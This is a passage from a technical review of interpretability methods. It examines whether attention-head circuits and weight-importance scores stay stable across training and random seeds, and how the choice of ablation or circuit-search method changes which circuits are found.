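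*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found the same turnover when it tracked subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are") in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but in each one the top three heads had changed by the end. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer carried the information at first, but a head two layers below them later became the most important.

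The neurons changed much less. At step 18,000, 21 neurons accounted for at least half of the effect at the subject's position, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the final step, 143,000. But Yao and colleagues found that as the new head took over, the neurons began working through it instead. A neuron can therefore keep its function while the circuit around it changes, and its persistence alone doesn't reveal that change.

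Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied induction heads in three models with about a billion active weights each. The study compared the first heads to pass a test for induction with the heads that passed it at the end of training. Only 29–33% of the heads in the two groups combined were in both. In one model, the groups differed only because more heads passed the test later. In the other two, some of the strongest early heads also stopped attending to the tokens that induction requires.

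Ablation showed that some heads that lost this attention pattern had stopped contributing to the circuit, while another had taken on a different role in it. Three early heads in Pythia-1B became attention sinks, which send most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect at the end of training. In the model OLMoE, one head instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is also useful for induction, and ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

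Attention sinks were the most stable heads in the study. In all three models, a head that became a sink stayed one, whereas heads took on specialized roles and later lost them. Selecting heads for stable behaviour would have favoured ones that had stopped contributing to induction.

Circuits can also change at the very end of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the indirect-object circuit in OLMo-2-1B scored 50–70% on a measure of necessity through most of training but only 9–13% after the final stages, which used curated text and a shrinking step size. By contrast, in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), five induction heads in a 124-million-weight model all kept their role when training moved to a similar collection of web text.

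### Gradients that agree

Looking for consistent gradients has a better justification. If most examples push a weight in the same direction, it is probably learning something they have in common. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, measured this with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio,

r = (E[g])² / Var(g),

where g is the weight's gradient on one example.

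The total effect of a weak but consistent push eventually exceeds that of random pushes, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while theirs grows only with the square root. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this for the effect of training on a network's outputs. Suppose a weight's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps, the consistent part and the typical random part both add up to 10. After 10,000 steps, they add up to 1,000 and 100. Unlike the Fisher score, the ratio doesn't change when a weight is rescaled, because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

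Liu and colleagues found that the average ratio rose early in training when image classifiers learned from real labels but stayed low when the labels were random, even though the networks fitted both. They also trained a small network to multiply two numbers. As the ratio rose for some of the weights leading out of its hidden neurons, most of the neurons they listed became more strongly correlated with the right answer. So during training, the ratio gives some information about which weights are learning a pattern.

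The ratio is much less informative in a fully trained network. At a minimum of the training loss, the mean gradient is zero for every weight, so the weight with slopes of 2, −2, 1 and −1 in the earlier example has a ratio of zero despite its high Fisher score. The ratio is high for weights that are still learning, and it can't distinguish a weight that has finished learning an essential function from one that never learned anything.

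Measuring the ratio on new examples doesn't solve this. When the true mean is zero, the ratio estimated from n examples is still about 1/n by chance. With 1,000 examples, the ranking of weights whose true ratios are well below 0.001 would therefore be mostly noise.

Experiments have found that the mean gradient fades in this way. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes an early "drift" phase, in which the mean gradients are much larger than their fluctuations, and a later "diffusion" phase, in which the means are much smaller than the fluctuations. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the diffusion phase begins when the training error levels off and usually takes up most of the training steps.

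Liu and colleagues' image classifiers are an apparent exception, because their average ratio stayed high throughout training. One likely reason is that these networks could fit every training example. If the errors on all examples shrink tenfold together, so do the gradients, and the ratio stays the same even as the mean approaches zero. A language model can't fit every example this way, because the next word is often uncertain, so its gradients still vary between examples when their mean is almost zero. The classifiers' ratio was also high only in relative terms. By the end of training, on average only about 56% of examples had gradients of the same sign for a given weight, which would correspond to a ratio of about 0.02 if the gradients were normally distributed.

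### Weights that recur across seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The reasoning is that the task probably requires a connection that appears with every seed, while one that appears only once is probably an accident. Comparing networks trained with different seeds could therefore help identify interference weights, which are often too large to filter out by size.

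Olah and colleagues tested weight stability on their toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies with different seeds and plotted each virtual weight in one against the same virtual weight in the other. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in all their results, which they compare to experiments shared at a lab meeting.

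The pentagon shows why this works and how it can go wrong. Every run arranges the five features in a pentagon, so the virtual weight from each feature to itself is always about 1. But their order around the pentagon is arbitrary. The virtual weight between features 1 and 2 is 0.31 if they are neighbours, as they are in half of the possible orders, and −0.81 otherwise. Two runs therefore agree on any given interference weight half the time by chance, while five runs all agree only one time in 16. Interference can also recur for reasons other than chance. Olah and colleagues had to choose the settings of their second toy model carefully, because with some settings both copies learned the same arrangement.

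The comparison also depends on knowing which weights correspond. In the toy model, the features are the network's own inputs, so the connection from feature 3 to feature 7 means the same thing in every copy. A stored weight's position has no such fixed meaning, because the order and scale of neurons are arbitrary. The weight in row 3 and column 7 of one network need not correspond to the weight in the same position in another, so comparing weights by position would make even essential ones look unstable. In a real model, researchers would first have to find the features in each copy and match them, perhaps by checking which are active on the same text. A matching mistake would make a real connection look like interference.

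Learned parameter components should be easier to compare. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with different seeds for the decomposition, keeping the network fixed. They matched each vector from one run to the most similar one from the other and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, using two training objectives.

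| What they compared | Average similarity across seeds | Similarity before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD input vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | not reported |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | not reported |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | not reported |
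| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 | not reported |

VPD's agreement is far above its starting level, but VPD still falls well short of finding the same parts each time. The low figure for whole matrices is less worrying than it looks, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is only 0.25. Transcoders with the usual objective were much more consistent, but they lost this advantage when they had to reproduce the final output, as VPD does.

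Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. That is a reasonable defence of VPD, but it weakens the heuristic, since a component that appears in only one of several equally faithful decompositions could still describe something the network does.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against treating recurrence as a sign of importance. It compares what attention heads represent in language models trained from different random starts. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and in the deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than others in the same layer. Changing how training penalized large weights made heads considerably more stable, so a head's stability depends partly on how the model is trained.

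### Lottery tickets

Some of the best-known results on stability come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To find such subnetworks, researchers train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from an earlier step and train again.

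Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when this works in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in different orders, and measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line, they counted the network as stable to training noise.

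Very sparse subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. For example, Frankle and colleagues cut the image classifier ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights. When they reset these weights to their initial values, the subnetwork was unstable, and its accuracy was 3.2 points below the full network's, no better than a random subnetwork's. When they reset the weights to their values from 500 steps into training, less than 1% of the way through, the subnetwork was stable. Resetting to about that point also let it match the full network's accuracy.

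This is good evidence that stability and trainability go together at these sparsities, but it concerns whole subnetworks. The test gives one number for all the weights, and two copies can pass it even if many of their individual weights differ, as long as the error stays low between them. The weights were also kept in the subnetwork because they were large, and the subnetwork performs the entire classification task, so the result doesn't show which weights serve which function.

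## Are circuits found in activations a sound yardstick?

Andersen and colleagues compared pruning scores with path patching and counted a head as missed if path patching had selected it but the pruning score had not. This is fair only if path patching selected the right heads. Any claim that a weight score misses a circuit depends on a similar assumption, which several recent studies give reasons to doubt.

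### Running the search again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search for it. They first used exact patching on single connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

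Averaging over prompts reduces this problem. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves an error of only about 5% in the average. But a circuit includes a connection only if its score passes a cut-off, so even a small error can change whether a connection with a score near the cut-off is included.

To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts at random 100 times and ran attribution-based searches on each new set. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Sets of newly generated prompts gave a higher average, 0.79. New prompts should change a circuit at least as much as redrawing the old ones, so 0.56 may exaggerate the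 instability.

The researcher's settings can matter more than the prompts. In one task, a model must complete a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" so that the second year is later. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, two searches produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, but the two circuits shared only three connections. The searches differed only in how they combined scores across prompts and what they replaced the original activations with.

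More data would reduce the variation that comes from sampling, but it would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of each circuit. The number of explanations grew steeply with network size. A weight score that matches one of several equally good circuits isn't wrong just because it doesn't match the others.

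### Different connections, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was to copy from a sequence of random words. After A B C D … A B C, for example, the model should continue with D, as an induction head would. They drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

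The search method ACDC goes through a model's connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a set amount.

Some connections appeared in only one condition. For example, if those found only for rare words were specific to rare words, adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions should raise accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy gain on the other conditions as a percentage of the gain on the condition where the connections appeared.

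| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Changing the band altered the circuits only slightly more than repeating the search did. The connections that seemed specialized helped almost equally everywhere, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three searches. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

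The circuits looked much more alike when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared them by the roles of their heads. Previous-token heads and induction heads mostly belonged to the shared part. In the largest model, the shared part included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. These 25 heads also had stronger weight connections to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, which is evidence, independent of ablation, for the mechanism.

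Redundancy probably explains the variation. If two routes do the same job, ACDC can remove either one but not both, and a small difference between prompts can determine which one stays.

But the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands copied words from the two more common bands with 92% accuracy, while circuits from the more common bands copied rarer words with only 72% accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped activation as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, so they may mostly have transferred an answer the model had already computed.

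Testing whole components instead of individual connections can also make a circuit look better than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points over keeping only those connections. Much of the performance of a circuit made of whole heads can therefore come from connections that the search rejected.

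The circuit found also depends on the search method. EAP-IG had the best average results of any attribution method on the original MIB benchmark, but its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy when they were the same size as ACDC's. The two methods' circuits overlapped only partly (Jaccard index 0.28–0.60), so a weight score could agree well with one method's circuits but poorly with the other's.

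### What replaces the missing part

Every ablation replaces a component's value with another, and the choice of replacement can reverse how components rank in importance. Suppose the output is the sum of two components, and we measure damage by the average squared change in the output. Component A always contributes 5, and component B contributes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. Setting A to zero does 25 units of damage, while setting B to zero does 1. Replacing A with its average, or with its value from a random prompt, does no damage, while the same replacements for B do 1 and 2 units.

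Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the prompt, but the new value can also mislead later layers, either by suggesting a different prompt or by producing a combination the network never met in training. They wanted to measure only the deletion, so they replaced each component with the constant that does the least damage:

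a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average L than the best constant. A random replacement's average L is the average over the values it might take, and the best constant has an L no higher than that average.

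On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling, which substitutes the component's value from a random prompt. Most of the damage that the older methods measured therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

The choice of replacement also affected their verdict on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. With optimal ablation, the hand-made circuit for this task looks close to the best possible, since the best circuit that Li and Janson could find at the same size had a KL divergence 29% lower. With the other replacements it looks poor, since automated searches found smaller circuits whose divergence was 84–85% lower.

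Optimal ablation could make a circuit look more complete than it is, because its fitted constants can carry information about the task, though not about a particular prompt. For example, the constants could make the model more likely to predict names in general.

Saliency estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, so it already uses zero as the replacement. If it disagrees with a circuit found through resampling, the two methods may simply be measuring the effects of different replacements. The choice of replacement also had a large effect in the copying experiment. In the largest model, adding the connections specific to one condition raised accuracy on that condition by 76 percentage points with resampling, 14 with mean ablation and less than one with zero ablation.

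### Adversarial ablation

A circuit can also pass a test because the ablated parts happen to cancel. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues showed this with the parameter subcomponents from VPD. On the prompt "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found one with six. They also searched for a set that would keep working when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, and how strongly, and found one with 150.

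| Subcomponents kept | Others switched off | Others at random strengths | Others at strengths chosen to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form the core of the two paths described earlier, one for femaleness and one for the verb, and they predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the small circuit they form lacks the parts that hold back competing predictions, so it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

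A second example shows that the mild test can give the wrong answer about the original model. Given a prompt with an open angle bracket, the original model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents from that model lowers the probability to 0.015. In the mild test, where everything outside the circuit is off, removing the same group from the circuit has no effect. Under adversarial ablation, removing it lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

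Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the research that finds subnetworks by masking. That is plausible, but these experiments used only VPD's subcomponents, so they don't show how often circuits made of heads or features would fail. The adversary can also be too strong. With enough steps it breaks even VPD's own decomposition, perhaps partly by adding up harmless interference. A failure after four steps, as in the princess example, is therefore much more worrying than one after several hundred.

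### Readable circuits can be unfaithful

Trustworthy circuits should be easiest to find in weight-sparse models, because each neuron has so few connections. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits much as Gao and colleagues had. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked readable.

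Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods", and "when" if the name was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Since training gave no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have created the behaviour through which nodes it removed.

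The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One head finds the name in the original model by attending strongly to it, but in the circuit it attends equally to every word. It still works because the circuit kept only value nodes that respond to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the original model but responded to female names with the opposite sign in the circuit.

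Another experiment used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the search prompts always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun to match the first person's gender, which is the right rule, or to be the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was mostly using the right rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs did well enough on the search prompts to keep. Many of those circuits followed the wrong rule and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

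Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. One cause may be the step that rescales activations before the output. Once the search has removed most nodes, this step amplifies whatever remains, so a small push towards the right word becomes a large one. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but made it worse in another. Drori also used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The results are therefore a reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' circuits, but they don't test those circuits directly.

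Drori also ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss. Most of the top 20 were missing from the circuits. The fault may lie with the circuits rather than the importance score, since they were unfaithful in other ways too. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and seemed to have no clear meaning. Drori suspects they keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. If so, the score correctly found parts the model needs, even though they can reasonably be left out of an explanation of how the model chooses a pronoun.

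### Which comparisons survive

Some of the evidence against weight scores doesn't depend on finding a circuit first. A weight that serves two features gets one score regardless of which circuit is correct, and rotating a network changes the scores on its weights without changing its output. Both results follow from the mathematics, so doubts about patching don't affect them.

Toy models can provide a better reference than patching. Mayner took the correct groups of subcomponents from the weights of toy networks, so Fisher cosine's failure on those networks is a valid result. The ten-parameter circuit for shortest paths is also a good reference, because theory predicted it and removing it destroyed the network's ability to find them. But even a simple network may not have a unique correct circuit, as the networks trained on logical functions show.

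In language models, a reference circuit is more convincing when several kinds of evidence support it. For example, attention patterns, ablation, weights and behaviour on random sequences all support the induction circuit. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to agree by accident. Agreement between two attribution methods would be much weaker evidence.

The comparison with path patching is only partly sound. Accelerated path patching recovered about 64% of the heads that path patching found, but nobody reported how many a second path patching search would recover on new prompts. If it recovered 70%, most of the apparent loss would be noise. Some pruned circuits also performed much worse than path patching circuits of about the same size. This is more informative, although it still depends on the type of ablation.

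Ji and colleagues' main finding, that the Fisher score mostly followed a trend across the whole model, holds even if their bracket circuit is incomplete. They compared each component's score with the effect of ablating that component, so they didn't need to know which components formed the circuit. Their comparison between components inside and outside the circuit is less secure because it does depend on knowing this.

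### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use networks in which researchers had planted the mechanisms. They could write each function as its own set of weight matrices and add the sets together. The correct answer for each weight in the combined network would then be how much each function contributes to it. Some networks should include backup routes and parts that cancel, because these mislead one-at-a-time ablation.

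To check their own method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required using a memorized table. In six of the ten models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and the table on the MLP layers. ACDC's circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect a real difference when it is large. But the researchers had not planted individual connections, so they couldn't check whether each circuit contained the right ones.

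The test should also vary superposition while keeping the functions the same, for instance by building the same 100 functions into networks with 200, 100 and 50 neurons. It should give every method the same information about which functions each input uses. A Fisher score averaged over all inputs is very unlikely to do as well as a method that uses this information, so the test should include Fisher scores computed separately for each function too.

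Researchers would then need to make several copies of each network, rescaling neurons and rotating activations in ways that leave the outputs exactly the same. Because the planted functions are complete matrices, researchers can apply the same changes to them and know the correct answer for every copy. They don't have to assume that any weight belongs to only one function.

This design would help explain a failure as well as detect it. If the scores work with 200 neurons but not with 50, superposition is the likely cause. If they work in the original network but not in the rotated copies, the problem is the basis. If they fail even with 200 neurons and no rotation, they probably measure something other than the function, such as how often the network uses it.

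Scores that pass would still need to be tested in an ordinary trained model, where no one knows the correct circuit. A sensible reference there would be the connections that most of several independent searches select, tested with more than one replacement value and a brief adversarial search. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 across 100 or more redrawn sets of prompts. The repeated searches would also show how closely patching results match each other, and a weight score can't reasonably be expected to match them more closely than that.
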